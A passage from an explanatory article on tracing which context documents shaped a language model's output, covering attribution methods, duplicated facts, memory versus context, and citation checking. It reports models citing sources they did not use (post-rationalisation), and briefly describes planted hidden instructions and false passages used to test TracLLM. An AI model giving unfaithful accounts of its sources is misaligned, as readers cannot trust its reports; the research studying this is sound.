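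To measure accuracy, Wang and colleagues planted texts that caused wrong answers, then checked how many of them each method found. In one test, they hid five copies of an instruction in long documents from MuSiQue, a question dataset. In another, they put up to five false passages among 50 search results for questions from the Natural Questions dataset. The table shows, for Llama 3.1 8B, the share of planted texts each method found and the average time per answer.

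| Method | Hidden instructions found | Time | False passages found | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 13% | 192 s | 24% | 33 s |
| One text at a time | 77% | 4 s | 87% | 2 s |
| ContextCite, 500 versions | 60% | 411 s | 83% | 180 s |
| Shapley, 5 or 10 random orders | 55% | 456 s | 82% | 152 s |
| Shapley, 20 random orders | 78% | 1,876 s | 89% | 304 s |
| TracLLM | 77% | 404 s | 89% | 144 s |

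Leave-one-out did badly because one planted text was usually enough to cause the wrong answer, so removing any single text left others that could still cause it. Across the study's six sets of documents, leave-one-out found only 13% to 34% of the planted texts. Testing each text alone was almost as accurate as TracLLM in these two tests, because one planted text was usually enough, and it took far less computation. But when Wang and colleagues split an attack between two texts that worked only together, testing each text alone found 14% of the hidden instructions and 36% of the false passages, compared with 95% and 91% for TracLLM.

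With planted attacks, researchers know which text caused the output, which is rare in this field. But these attacks are written to affect the output strongly. An earlier article that the model was never supposed to use again may have a weaker influence, so these tests don't show how well TracLLM would find it.

#### TokenShapley

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces individual tokens, such as the "4" in "4 MB". It calculates exact Shapley values, but for a simpler system that stands in for the language model. For every token in the context, the method stores a numerical representation of the preceding words. To trace the "4", it looks for the stored words that most resemble "Birch limits messages to" and checks whether the token after them is also "4". In the simplest version, which uses only the closest match, the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number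 of tokens.

On QuoteSum, where people have marked which passage each short answer comes from, TokenShapley chose the right passage for 91% to 93% of answers. On a second dataset, Verifiability-Granular, it did so for 82% to 85%. These scores mostly measure whether the method finds the passage a person would cite. TokenShapley did less well than ContextCite at finding text that affected the model. On news summaries by Llama 3, removing the sentences TokenShapley selected lowered the log-probability by 1.01, compared with 1.38 for ContextCite with 64 versions. For summaries by Mistral, the figures were 1.33 and 1.48.

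TokenShapley would probably match the figure in the Birch article with "Alder limits messages to 4 MB". It would find the same match if the model had made up the limit and happened to choose 4, because it doesn't test what the model would write without the Alder article. Its result is therefore better treated as a clue to which sentence to remove.

#### Sketching

In November 2026, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, presented a way to estimate every leave-one-out score without removing each source in turn. Their method masks text gradually, as if each source had a dial $w$ that runs from 0 (fully present) to 1 (fully masked). For one source, the score at setting $w$ is approximately

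$$v(w) \approx v(0) + c_1 w + c_2 w^2 + c_3 w^3 + \dots,$$

so the score with that source masked is $v(0) + c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + \dots$. A standard calculation called backpropagation gives $c_1$ for every source at once. The method estimates the later terms by turning all the dials in random combinations, a technique called sketching.

If the later terms shrink quickly enough, a condition Liaw and colleagues call stability, the number of model evaluations depends on the accuracy required and not on the length of the context. The number needed to get all the scores to within an error proportional to $\varepsilon$ grows as $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$. They also prove that no method with the same kind of access to the model can do fundamentally better. Each evaluation takes more computation than an ordinary pass because it also calculates how the score responds to the dials.

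Liaw and colleagues tested a model with 1 billion parameters on one prompt containing 12 short passages. One passage described a coating that turns blue when heated, and the question asked for its colour. The estimated terms shrank over the four orders they measured, as the stability condition requires. They call the experiment a proof of concept and note that, with only 12 passages, removing each one in turn may be faster than their method. They have not shown that the stability condition holds for large models or long articles. Like AttriBoT, the method estimates leave-one-out scores, so it has the same difficulty with duplicated facts.

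### Facts that appear in several places

Suppose the user pasted Alder's specification into the chat before the model wrote the Alder article. The 4 MB limit is then in both texts, and perhaps also in a summary of the conversation. If the editor removes only the article, the model can still copy the limit from the specification, so the drop may be close to zero even though the limit came from the earlier task.

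In an October 2026 study, Yuan and colleagues measured how often this happens with questions about long documents that contain charts and tables. In one example, a survey report states in four places that 92% of voters had seen more mudslinging than in past elections. The official answer key lists only a chart on page 7. It omits a sentence on the same page, and a second chart and a sentence on page 34.

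In the masking test, the researchers gave each model six pages, including the listed evidence and at least one other copy of the fact. They covered the listed evidence, then every copy they had found, and checked whether the answer was still correct. They ran the same test on control questions whose key figure or phrase they had found only in the listed place. The percentages in the table are shares of the questions that the model answered correctly with nothing covered.

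| Model | Questions with copies | Still correct, listed evidence covered | Still correct, all known copies covered | Controls still correct, listed evidence covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% | 16% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% | 33% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76% | 20% | 11% |

For 41% to 56% of the questions with copies of the evidence, depending on the model, the model still gave the answer when the listed evidence was covered but not when all known copies were covered. A test that removed only the listed evidence would not have shown that these answers depended on the document. Covering random lines of the same total area changed only 4% to 10% of answers.

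The 41% to 56% range comes from small sets of questions that Yuan and colleagues chose because they contained copies, so it is not the rate for documents in general. In a broader sample, about a fifth of questions had a copy outside the listed evidence. A language model made the original labels, and two people who checked 60 of the questions found that it had missed some copies.

The researchers' removals were also incomplete. In 14 of the 19 control questions that GPT-6.1 Sol still answered correctly, the fact remained somewhere on the pages. If removing the Alder article produces no drop, an editor should look again for copies before deciding that the model didn't need the article.

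The study also tested ContextCite on the text-only model. When copies were present, the listed evidence had an average rank of 13.0, compared with 2.7 in the controls, and received about a third as much credit. All the copies together received about as much credit as the single piece of evidence in a control, because ContextCite had divided it among them. An editor will therefore measure the earlier task's influence more fairly by adding up the scores for the Alder specification, the Alder article and any summary of them than by looking for a single high score.

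Software can help find the copies. Yuan and colleagues had a model write the fact as a sentence, find passages that might contain it, and check whether each one stated the same fact. Covering the confirmed passages had 78% of the effect of covering all the copies they had labelled. Covering every passage with the right figure or phrase lowered the number of correct answers even more, but it covered three times as much of the pages, and only 27% of the extra passages were real copies. A search for "4 MB" would also find unrelated passages, such as one about a 4 MB cache, and removing those makes it harder to tell why the score changed.

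### Writing the article again

The regeneration test lets the whole article change. If the Alder article led the model to include a heading about message size, a new version generated without the Alder article may have neither the heading nor the limit. The scoring test would miss this because it keeps the heading.

Suppose the model writes the Birch article 20 times with the Alder article in the context and 20 times with filler of the same length instead. The claim of a 4 MB limit appears in 9 of the first 20 articles and none of the other 20.

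| | Limit of 4 MB | No such limit |
|---|---|---|
| With the Alder article | 9 | 11 |
| With filler | 0 | 20 |

*Fisher's exact test* gives the probability of a difference at least this uneven if the Alder article had no effect. In that case, the nine articles with the claim could have fallen into either group by chance. The probability that all nine would fall into the first group is

$$\frac{\binom{20}{9}}{\binom{40}{9}} \approx 0.0006.$$

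The probability that all nine would fall into the same group, whichever it was, is twice that, or about 0.001. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the difference.

A single new article would show very little. Even with the Alder article in the context, 11 of the 20 versions didn't mention the 4 MB limit, so one version without it after removing Alder could easily be luck. Five runs with Alder and five with filler are not enough either. If the claim appeared in two of the five Alder runs and none of the filler runs, the two-sided p-value would be about 0.44.

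Twenty runs still leave the rates uncertain. Nine out of 20 is compatible with a true rate between about 23% and 68%, and none out of 20 with a rate of up to about 17%.

The 45% in this test need not match the 13.5% from the scoring test, because the score is the probability of the exact words "4 MB" after a particular opening, while the count includes any sentence in the article that gives this limit. The editor should decide before the runs which other wordings to include, such as "four megabytes" or "4,000 KB", and should ideally count the matches without knowing which group each article belongs to.

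The same 40 articles can test every suspicious statement at once. In the longer Birch article, 12 of the 40 statements matched only the Alder article. Even if none of the 12 depended on it, an editor who accepted any result below 0.05 could get a false alarm. A simple remedy is to divide the threshold by 12, which gives about 0.004. The result for the 4 MB limit would still pass.

### Filler instead of deletion

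Deleting the Alder article also shortens the context, moves the Birch document closer to the beginning, and may make the request the first task in the conversation instead of the second. Any of these changes could affect what the model writes. Replacing the article with filler of the same length avoids these changes, as in the test by Huang and colleagues, which used passages from Wikipedia.

ContextCite deletes a source's tokens, though Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention a placeholder as an alternative. A short placeholder shows that something is missing but doesn't preserve the length. For the scoring test, filler is also safer when the document is long, because deleting thousands of tokens changes more than deleting one sentence. The filler should match the document's length in tokens, since texts with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens.

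The choice of filler determines what the test measures:

| What replaces the Alder article | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| Nothing | its content, together with the change in length and position |
| Unrelated text of the same length | all of its content, including the subject and the outline |
| An article about another queue that gives no size limit | the details that are specific to Alder |
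| The Alder article with 4 MB changed to 7 MB | the effect of the figure itself |

The result of 9 to 0 with unrelated filler shows that something in the Alder article led to the claim, but it doesn't prove that the model copied the number. The article may only have prompted the model to include a size limit, and the model may then have filled in 4 MB because it's a common value.

The altered copy can separate these explanations. If the new articles give a limit of 7 MB about as often as the old ones gave 4 MB, the model is copying the figure. If they still give 4 MB, the Alder article is supplying the topic and the number comes from somewhere else. The editor has to change the figure everywhere it appears, including in summaries and saved notes. Otherwise, the context will contain both values, and the model could repeat either one.

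Everything else should stay the same, including the model version, the temperature and the instructions. Alternating between the two kinds of context is safer than running all of one kind first, in case the provider changes the system partway through.

### What closed models prevent

The scoring test requires the model's probability for text that the editor supplies. Anyone who can run an open-weight model can calculate this. Wang and colleagues note that it may be impossible with a closed model such as GPT-4o, which users can reach only through the provider's interface. In that case, ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM cannot work in their original form. The sketching method requires even more access, because it changes the model's attention and calculates how the score responds.

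Wang and colleagues adapted TracLLM to closed models by having the model write a new answer and measuring how closely its wording matches the original answer. They measured this with BLEU, a translation metric based on shared word sequences. TracLLM's scores of 95% and 91% on the attacks split between two texts came from applying this method to GPT-4o-mini. Those attacks changed the whole answer, but in a long article, replacing "4 MB" with "8 MB" would barely change the BLEU score, so it is better to count how often the claim itself appears.

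An editor could also score the closed model's article with an open model, as AttriBoT does with smaller models. But Liu and colleagues tested small models from the same family as the large one, with similar designs and training, so their correlations of 0.88 to 0.94 don't measure how well an open model would stand in for another company's closed one. If removing the Alder article made "4 MB" much less likely for the open model, the editor would have a reason to run the regeneration test on the closed one.

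The regeneration test also works with closed models, because it only requires sending a context and reading the result. It takes much longer, since it involves generating 40 new articles instead of computing three or four scores. It can also fail if the application adds saved memories or summaries that the editor cannot see. The context in the "filler" runs may then still contain the 4 MB limit, so a claim that appears equally often in both groups could still have come from Alder. The editor can avoid most of this problem by sending requests directly through the provider's API and supplying the whole conversation. But this tests the model without the application's memory, which may be how the limit got into the article.

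## What if the model already knew the fact?

Deleting a document from the context leaves the model's weights unchanged. If the model learned a fact in training, it can still state that fact after an editor removes every document that mentions it, so removal tests may show no change in the output.

The earlier scores for "Birch uses Raft" are for a model with little knowledge of Birch. Suppose instead that Birch is a well-known product that the model learned about in training, so the score is −2 even with no documents.

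| | Fact new to the model | Fact already known |
|---|---|---|
| Score with one or both documents | −2 | −2 |
| Score with neither | −8 | −2 |
| Leave-one-out, each document | 0 | 0 |
| One text at a time, each document | 6 | 0 |
| Shapley value, each document | 3 | 0 |

Every method now gives both documents a score of zero, although the Birch document states the fact and the Alder article makes the same claim about Alder. An irrelevant document, such as a restaurant review, would also score zero. A low score can therefore mean either that a document is irrelevant or that the model already knew what it says.

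There is a limit to how large a drop can be. A log-probability can't be higher than 0, so for any document $d$ and statement $s$,

$$\text{LOO}(d) \le -\log p(s \mid C \text{ without } d).$$

If the model gives the statement a probability of 13.5% without the document, the drop can't exceed 2, even if the document makes the statement certain. The 4 MB limit scored −9 without the Alder article, so its drop could have been as large as 9.

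### Teaching the model the facts first

Outsiders rarely know exactly what a model learned in training. To control what the models knew, Trinh and colleagues taught them new material by fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen texts, and compared attribution scores before and after.

They distinguish the effect of a passage's text from the role of the knowledge it carries. In one of their examples, a passage correctly says that df.append() works in version 1 of pandas, a Python library. A model that already knows this may give the same answer without the passage, so the passage gets a low score. Software that discards low-scoring passages would then remove the evidence a reader needs to check the answer.

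The WMDP-Cyber++ dataset has 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. Each question comes with six passages, three from the texts used for fine-tuning and three from texts the researchers held back. GPT-4o rated the passages for relevance and joined the selected ones into a single document. When the models answered without any documents, fine-tuning raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 42.2% to 76.6% and Qwen3 8B's from 53.8% to 96.8%.

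The first test measured how closely each attribution method's ranking of the passages before fine-tuning matched its ranking afterward. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, and agreement near the top of the list counts most.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
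| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

These scores are very low. Two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.33 on average, so the 0.34 for AttriBoT and TracLLM is close to chance.

The new knowledge may not be the only reason the rankings changed. Fine-tuning can change a model in other ways, and ContextCite samples randomly, so it could rank the passages differently on a second run with the same model. Fine-tuning another copy on unrelated text would help separate these effects, but Trinh and colleagues describe no such comparison. The drop in scores is better evidence that the new knowledge had an effect. After fine-tuning, scores generally fell for the three methods based on the probability of the response, as they should if the model relied less on the passages. TokenShapley's scores, which come from the model's internal representations, hardly changed, but its rankings were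 about as unstable as those of the other methods, which suggests that something besides prior knowledge also reordered the passages.

A stable ranking isn't necessarily a good one, so Trinh and colleagues also measured how much the top-ranked passages helped the original models answer correctly. TracLLM did best on this measure overall, despite its unstable rankings. With Qwen3 32B, its top three passages alone raised accuracy as much as all six did. Removing those three reduced the gain by only 44%, presumably because the other passages contained some of the same information.

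### Turning scores into source labels

The second test was whether the scores could show which passages came from the fine-tuning texts (labelled "weights") and which from the held-back texts (labelled "context"). Each question had three passages of each kind, so guessing would be right half the time. All four methods were about as accurate as guessing, and the best result was 52%, for TokenShapley with Llama.

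Attribution methods produce numbers, not source labels, so Trinh and colleagues wrote rules to convert them. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, a passage counted as context if it received at least one sixth of the total positive score, which is an equal share for six passages. For ContextCite and TracLLM, they divided each positive score by the highest one to get a value $r$ between 0 and 1, and labelled the passage "context" if

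$$r \ge p(1-r), \quad \text{that is, if} \quad r \ge \frac{p}{1+p},$$

where $p$ measures how well the model can produce the response without documents. If it can do so perfectly, a passage needs at least half of the top score.

Both rules label the top passage "context" whenever any score is positive, even if the model answered entirely from memory. They also label low-scoring passages "weights", though some may be irrelevant. A different rule might do better than 52%.

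Trinh and colleagues kept only questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without documents and the original model did not, which would make the task hard for any rule. The fine-tuned model needed none of the six passages, so removing a held-back passage should matter about as little as removing a familiar one. The "context" label records where the researchers got a passage, but the model may have got its answer elsewhere. The result supports their argument that removing passages can't separate the two sources when the model knows the answer. It doesn't show how well the methods would work on an article that mixes familiar and unfamiliar facts.

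Fine-tuning is also an imperfect substitute for ordinary training. The models were trained on a narrow collection three times, and they may recall its facts more readily than one that appeared once among billions of web pages. The original models could already answer about half of the questions, partly by guessing, so some of the held-back material may have been in their weights too. Trinh and colleagues suggest repeating the study with other fine-tuning methods and settings.

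### Reading the source from the model's activations

If removing text can't reveal where an answer came from, the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it writes) might. Brink and colleagues trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses these activations to predict whether an answer came from the context or from the weights.

A probe has to learn from examples where the source of the answer is known. Brink and colleagues built a set of these, AttriWiki, from Wikipedia passages. If a model could supply a name from memory, they removed it from the passage, so the model had to recall it. Otherwise they left it in, so the model had to take it from the passage. The model then completed a sentence about the passage. This gave between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three models.

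The best probes scored up to 0.96 out of 1 on AttriWiki examples they had not been trained on. Classifiers given only the passages' text scored about 0.65, so they could get some of the answers from the wording alone, but far from all.

The probe's accuracy was 92% or higher on two sets of questions from other sources. But every question in one set came with a passage containing the answer, and the other set had no passages, so a probe that only detected whether a passage was present would also have done well. Brink and colleagues tested for this by pairing facts the model knew with irrelevant passages, and the probe still attributed 92% of the answers to the model's weights. It was less reliable (72%) when an irrelevant passage happened to contain the answer. When passages contradicted what the model knew, the probe scored 0.77 to 0.81.

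"Birch uses Raft" is harder to trace because the fact may be in both the context and the model's memory. In such cases, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the context. Brink and colleagues conclude that models usually use the context rather than memory. That is plausible, but they had no independent record of which source the model had used, and they had designed AttriWiki to exclude these cases.

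AttriWiki also leaves out numbers and dates, so using the probe to classify "24 hours" or "4 MB" would go beyond its training data. Each model needs its own probe, and closed models don't expose their activations. A result of "context" also wouldn't show whether a detail came from the Birch document or the Alder article.

#### The Attribution Blind Spot

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, compared a model's activations with and without a document in the context. They trained a classifier on the differences to predict whether the document had been in the model's training data. Their main test used 250 Wikipedia passages per model. They classed passages from before March 2017 as seen and passages from after February 2018 as unseen.

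The classifier would rank a passage from a model's training data above one from outside it 71% to 95% of the time across the nine models Yu and colleagues tested. Methods that used only the probability of the text did so 55% to 60% of the time. When the researchers matched the passages by topic for three of the models, the results changed little. On another collection, MIMIR, the classifier did no better than chance.

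The paper attributes the MIMIR result to a difference in where the seen and unseen texts came from, but such a difference would normally make the two groups easier to tell apart. Another possible explanation is that the models had already seen many of the "unseen" passages. All nine models came out in 2024, and their developers probably trained them on newer copies of Wikipedia, which would include those passages. The classifier may also have partly learned to distinguish older pages from newer ones, and matching by topic wouldn't rule that out.

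Even with perfect labels, knowing that a model had seen a document in training would show only that it could have answered from memory. Yu and colleagues write that their method "does not certify which source an individual generation used". *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit in a study of models' internal states, which could not distinguish a model having a useful document from a model using it.

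### Changing the fact in the document

An editor can also use an altered copy, like the one with 7 MB in place of 4 MB, to find out whether the model used a document or its memory. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) did this in *Cited but Unused* with models that were given retrieved passages to answer questions from. They replaced a value in the passages, typically a year, with a false one and asked again. If the model gave the false value, they concluded that it had used the passages. If it gave the original, they concluded that it had answered from memory. They set aside answers with neither value, and generally those with both.

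By this test, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the classifiable answers came from memory, depending on the model. The rate also depended on the size of the change. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when the false year was 2 to 5 years from the true one, 8.2% at 18 to 40 years and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. Small changes are safer because an implausible value may make a model answer from memory when it would otherwise have used the document.

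An early version of the test left the passage titles unedited, which roughly doubled the measured rates. An editor who changes a value in the Birch document should therefore change it in the title, headings and file name too. Larger models may also detect the change. In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5-14B's answer gave the false value but also included the true one and an objection that the source seemed wrong.

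For the Raft statement, the editor can give each document a different false value. Paxos and Zab are two other consensus algorithms. If the Birch document says Paxos and the Alder article says Zab, one test can distinguish three sources:

| Algorithm the new article gives for Birch | Likely source |
|---|---|
| Paxos | the Birch document |
| Zab | the Alder article |
| Raft | training, or a mention the editor missed |
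| none, or more than one | undecided |

As with the other regeneration tests, the editor has to run this one more than once. The editor also has to change any details that would reveal the original, such as a description of how Raft elects its leader.

This test creates a conflict that the original context didn't have. Brink and colleagues criticise such methods for confusing where an answer came from with how a model settles a conflict. If the model writes "Paxos" in 19 of 20 articles, it clearly follows the Birch document when the sources conflict. It probably took "Raft" from that document the first time too, but the sources all matched then, so it didn't have to choose between them. The altered copy should also look as official as the original, because *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) describes a model whose answer changed with the stated authority of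 a claim.

Interpreting the result also requires checking what the model knows. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) points out that a model may follow a false value because it favors the context over what it knows, or because it never knew the true value. To tell these apart, the study first tested recall without any conflicting text.

### Inventing the whole product

The editor could also replace everything the model could recognise. Birch would become an invented product with a new name, company and figures, and the editor would ask for an article about that product. Any distinctive detail from the altered document that appears in the article must then have come from the context.

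*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) did this with the opening sections of 100 Wikipedia articles. A model generated names for the invented people, places and organisations, and the researchers checked that none of them appeared in Wikipedia or a web search. Software generated new numbers and dates under rules that kept the text consistent, so that totals still added up and events stayed in order. Each document took about two hours to prepare, which is a lot of work for one suspect article.

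All nine models tested did worse on the invented versions. On reasoning questions whose answers depended on the replaced details, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. But when models got these questions wrong, they gave the real-world answer only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time. Unfamiliar names seem to make a document harder to work with even when the model isn't answering from memory. If an article about the invented queue contains more errors than the one about Birch, the unfamiliar names may be the cause.

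Replacing only some of the details in a document can lower accuracy more than replacing all of them. As Tighidet and colleagues changed more of each document, accuracy fell until about half was invented, then partly recovered. They attribute this to a conflict between the invented claims and the familiar names that remained.

It is hard to be sure that an invented name is new to a model. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) could check this because the models it tested were trained only on The Pile, a public collection of text. In samples of invented names, the typical name appeared in The Pile no more than twice. Most developers don't publish their training data, and *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that screening cannot guarantee that a name is absent from such models' training data.

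Using a fact that became public after the model's training ended takes less work, because nobody has to invent anything. If last week's release notes gave Birch a new retention period, the model can't have learned it in training, but it could still guess a common value such as 48 hours. *ContinuousBench* (2026) tested models on facts from two collections they hadn't trained on. The models answered about 1% of the questions correctly for one collection and 10% to 14% for the other, which covered news. As with planted markers, an unusual value such as 37 hours is safer.

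### Writing the article with no documents

The simplest test is to ask for the Birch article several times without supplying any documents. If "Birch uses Raft" appears in most of the articles, the model could have written it without the document, but it may still have used the document when it had one. Abbas and colleagues found that comparing a model's probabilities with and without the passages was the best of ten ways to predict which answers came from memory, but they concluded that the comparison measures what the model had memorized rather than which source it used.

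If the statement doesn't appear, the model may still know the fact. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) shows that recall can depend on the form of the request. In one small model, changing the internal state linked to that form lowered accuracy from 99.9% to 55.0%, though the facts in its weights stayed the same. An editor should also ask the model about the algorithm directly, in several ways.

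Instructions can suppress recall too. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that was told to answer only from the context. It could name a football player's team when it had no passages, but declined to answer in all 147 runs when given three irrelevant passages per question. If the original request said "use only the document", a run with filler and the same instruction might wrongly suggest that the model can't recall a fact. A run without the instruction tests memory better, but no longer reproduces the conditions in which the model wrote the article.

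Documents can also affect what a model recalls. *DisentQA* (2022) trained models to give one answer from the context and another from memory. The memory answers still changed with the context, though they were meant to be independent of it. The answer a model gives without any documents can therefore differ from what it would recall with the Birch document in its context.

### Why none of these tests proves fabrication

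Suppose that neither document gives a throughput figure, but the article says 1.2 million messages a second. The model may be remembering a published test of Birch, or a forum post that was wrong, or it may be guessing. Running the model repeatedly without documents and looking for an outside source gives some evidence:

| Possible origin | Runs without documents | Reliable outside source |
|---|---|---|
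| True memory | usually the same figure | confirms it |
| False memory | usually the same figure | contradicts it |
| Guess | often different figures | usually contradicts it, but may match by luck |

Getting the same figure each time is only weak evidence that the model had learned it. At a temperature of zero, the model will usually repeat a guess, and at higher temperatures it may still tend to produce a round number that is common in articles about queues. Getting different figures doesn't rule out that the model had learned the fact either, because it may have learned several real results from different hardware.

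The editor can also ask for the throughput of a queue that doesn't exist. If the model answers 1.2 million again, the figure is probably a default guess, though it could still be right for Birch, and the model could have learned it. If the model gives a different number or declines to answer, the name "Birch" may have prompted a memory, which could be true or false.

An outside source can show whether the figure is correct, but not where the model got it. If Birch's makers have never published a figure, the editor may not be able to tell whether it's right either. The editor can still remove the claim as unsupported without showing that the model made it up.

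## Can the model say where a statement came from?

An editor who can't rerun the model may ask it where the 4 MB limit came from. The article may also include a citation or quotation that seems to identify the source. The table shows how much the model's answer, a citation and a quotation can each establish about where the limit came from.

| What the model supplies | What an editor can establish from it | What it leaves open |
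|---|---|---|
| A citation | whether the cited document exists and supports the statement | whether the model used the document |
| A quotation | whether the document contains those words, and whether they support the statement | whether the statement came from that passage |
| An explanation given later | what the model reports about its sources | whether the report is true |

For example, a citation and a quotation for "Birch uses Raft" can both be correct even if the model took the fact from the Alder article.

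### Checking a quotation

A quotation is the easiest of the three to check, because software can search the source for the exact words. But the search has to accept more than exact matches. *GRACE* (2026), a set of questions about Canadian law, separates exact matches from quotations that differ only in spacing or formatting, and from those that join several fragments of the source. One model often joined the opening of a legal provision to the relevant subparagraph and left out the text between them. A search for the whole string would have classed these legitimate quotations as fabricated.

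An editor still has to read joined fragments in their original context. If the Birch document contained the sentence "Birch keeps messages for 24 hours, or 48 hours in the paid version", a model could join "Birch keeps messages for" to "48 hours". Both fragments are in the document, but the combined quotation is misleading. The search should also cover only the Birch document, not the whole conversation.

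Asking another model to confirm a quotation is a poor substitute for a text search. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models detected legal citations to the wrong page. In one group of hard cases, the passage quoted the cited authority word for word. In 92% of GPT-5's wrong acceptances in this group, the quoted words were not on the cited page. About two thirds of all wrong acceptances included a claim that the page "expressly states" or "directly supports" the point.

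An exact quotation can also fail to support the statement beside it. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) had three models back up clinical claims with quotations, then used a language model to judge whether the quotations supported each claim that had at least one exact quotation. By a strict standard, they supported 36.2% of GPT-4.1 mini's claims, 62.4% of GPT-5.4 mini's and 79.0% of GPT-5 mini's. By a lenient standard, they supported 87.4% to 99.8%. GPT-5.4 mini's strict rate was 77.2% for claims of under 25 words and 51.5% for claims of 35 words or more. Longer claims may contain details that the quotation doesn't cover, though GPT-5 mini's rate hardly changed with length.

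A long exact quotation is good evidence of where the quoted words came from, if the same passage doesn't appear elsewhere in the context. It is weaker evidence of where the accompanying statement came from, because the model can write the statement first and then copy a sentence that agrees with it.

### Citations save time

An editor can use a citation to decide where to look, even if it doesn't show what the model used. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI answers faster when they had supporting passages than when they had only the full PDF. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026), people verified claims successfully 94% of the time when the evidence sentences were in ranked order, compared with 74% when they had a selected set. With the ranked sentences, they also read fewer before deciding, an average of 2.48 instead of 3.85.

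Easy access to the source seems to matter more than the model's explanation. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people could open the evidence on the same screen as the claim, and about two thirds opened every document. With that evidence, they evaluated the AI's output successfully regardless of the type of explanation. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes ordinary inline citations as hard to verify and presents an interface that shows the cited excerpts. For the Birch article, a citation that quotes the relevant sentence would therefore be more useful than one that names only the document.

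### Correct and faithful citations

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguished two properties of a citation that earlier work had often confused. A citation is *correct* if the cited document supports the statement. It is *faithful* if the document also was in the model's context and had a causal effect on the statement.

In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin. One document in its context states this, and another mentions only Berlin's nightlife. If the model takes the answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the answer comes from the model's training and the model then cites the first document because it agrees, the citation is correct but unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues call this *post-rationalisation*. Both processes produce the same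 sentence with the same citation, so a reader can't tell from the text which one occurred. Post-rationalisation can also produce an incorrect citation, if the model cites the nightlife document because it contains the word "Berlin".

Applied to the Birch article, the two properties give four combinations:

| | The cited document contributed | The cited document did not contribute |
|---|---|---|
| It supports the statement | "Birch uses Raft", taken from the Birch document and citing it | the same sentence and citation, but taken from the Alder article |
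| It does not support the statement | "Birch limits messages to 4 MB", citing the Alder article | the same limit, citing the Birch document |

The bottom-left citation would be the most useful for tracing contamination, because it names the document that the limit came from. It still isn't faithful by this definition, which requires the cited document to support the statement as well as have a causal effect on it.

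Some systems post-rationalise by design. They write the answer first and then search for documents to cite, so the citations can't record what the model used to write it. A model that writes its citations along with its answer may cite what it used, but this isn't guaranteed.

#### The 2024 experiment

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to answer from documents. The model answered questions from a public dataset using five retrieved passages. The researchers then took a short phrase for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different document and asked the question again. Adding the phrase doesn't make that document answer the question, so they treated a citation of the document as a sign of post-rationalisation.

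The researchers altered documents to attract a citation and measured how often the model cited them. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random document (116 of 936), in 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and in 55% when the model had cited it for something else. The 57% covers only altered documents, so it doesn't mean that more than half of the model's ordinary citations were post-rationalised.

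### A controlled version of the experiment

In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model had to answer from five passages and end every sentence with exactly one citation. The test had three steps:

1. Take four consecutive words from a sentence in the answer and add them to a passage that the answer did not cite.
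2. Run the model again with the altered passage.
3. Find the sentence in the new answer that best matches the original, and check whether it now cites the altered passage.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of an unrelated Batman episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article about Ledger was still in its context.

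They also measured how often the model would have cited the passage without the added words, and subtracted this from the result:

$$\text{attributable rate} = P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{words added}) - P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{no words added}).$$

In the main test, the second term is zero by design. Without the added words, the context is the same as the original, so at temperature zero the model gives its original answer, which didn't cite that passage.

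The subtraction matters more when the altered passage is one the answer already cites for a different sentence. The model had cited all of these passages before anyone added the words, and it cited them somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time. The change had therefore made citations less common, so the high rate alone is not evidence of widespread post-rationalisation. Wallat and colleagues had no comparison without added words, so their 55% is hard to interpret.

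The next table gives the rates for the main test. The first three sets of questions use Wikipedia passages, and RAGTruth uses other web pages. The last three columns show rates for models that other researchers trained from the same base model to search for information.

| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
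| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan put the base model's rate on the Wikipedia questions at roughly one citation in seven, but their counts add up to 145 of 1,123, or about one in eight. The rate on RAGTruth is much lower, so a figure from one set of questions can't be used as a general rate for a model.

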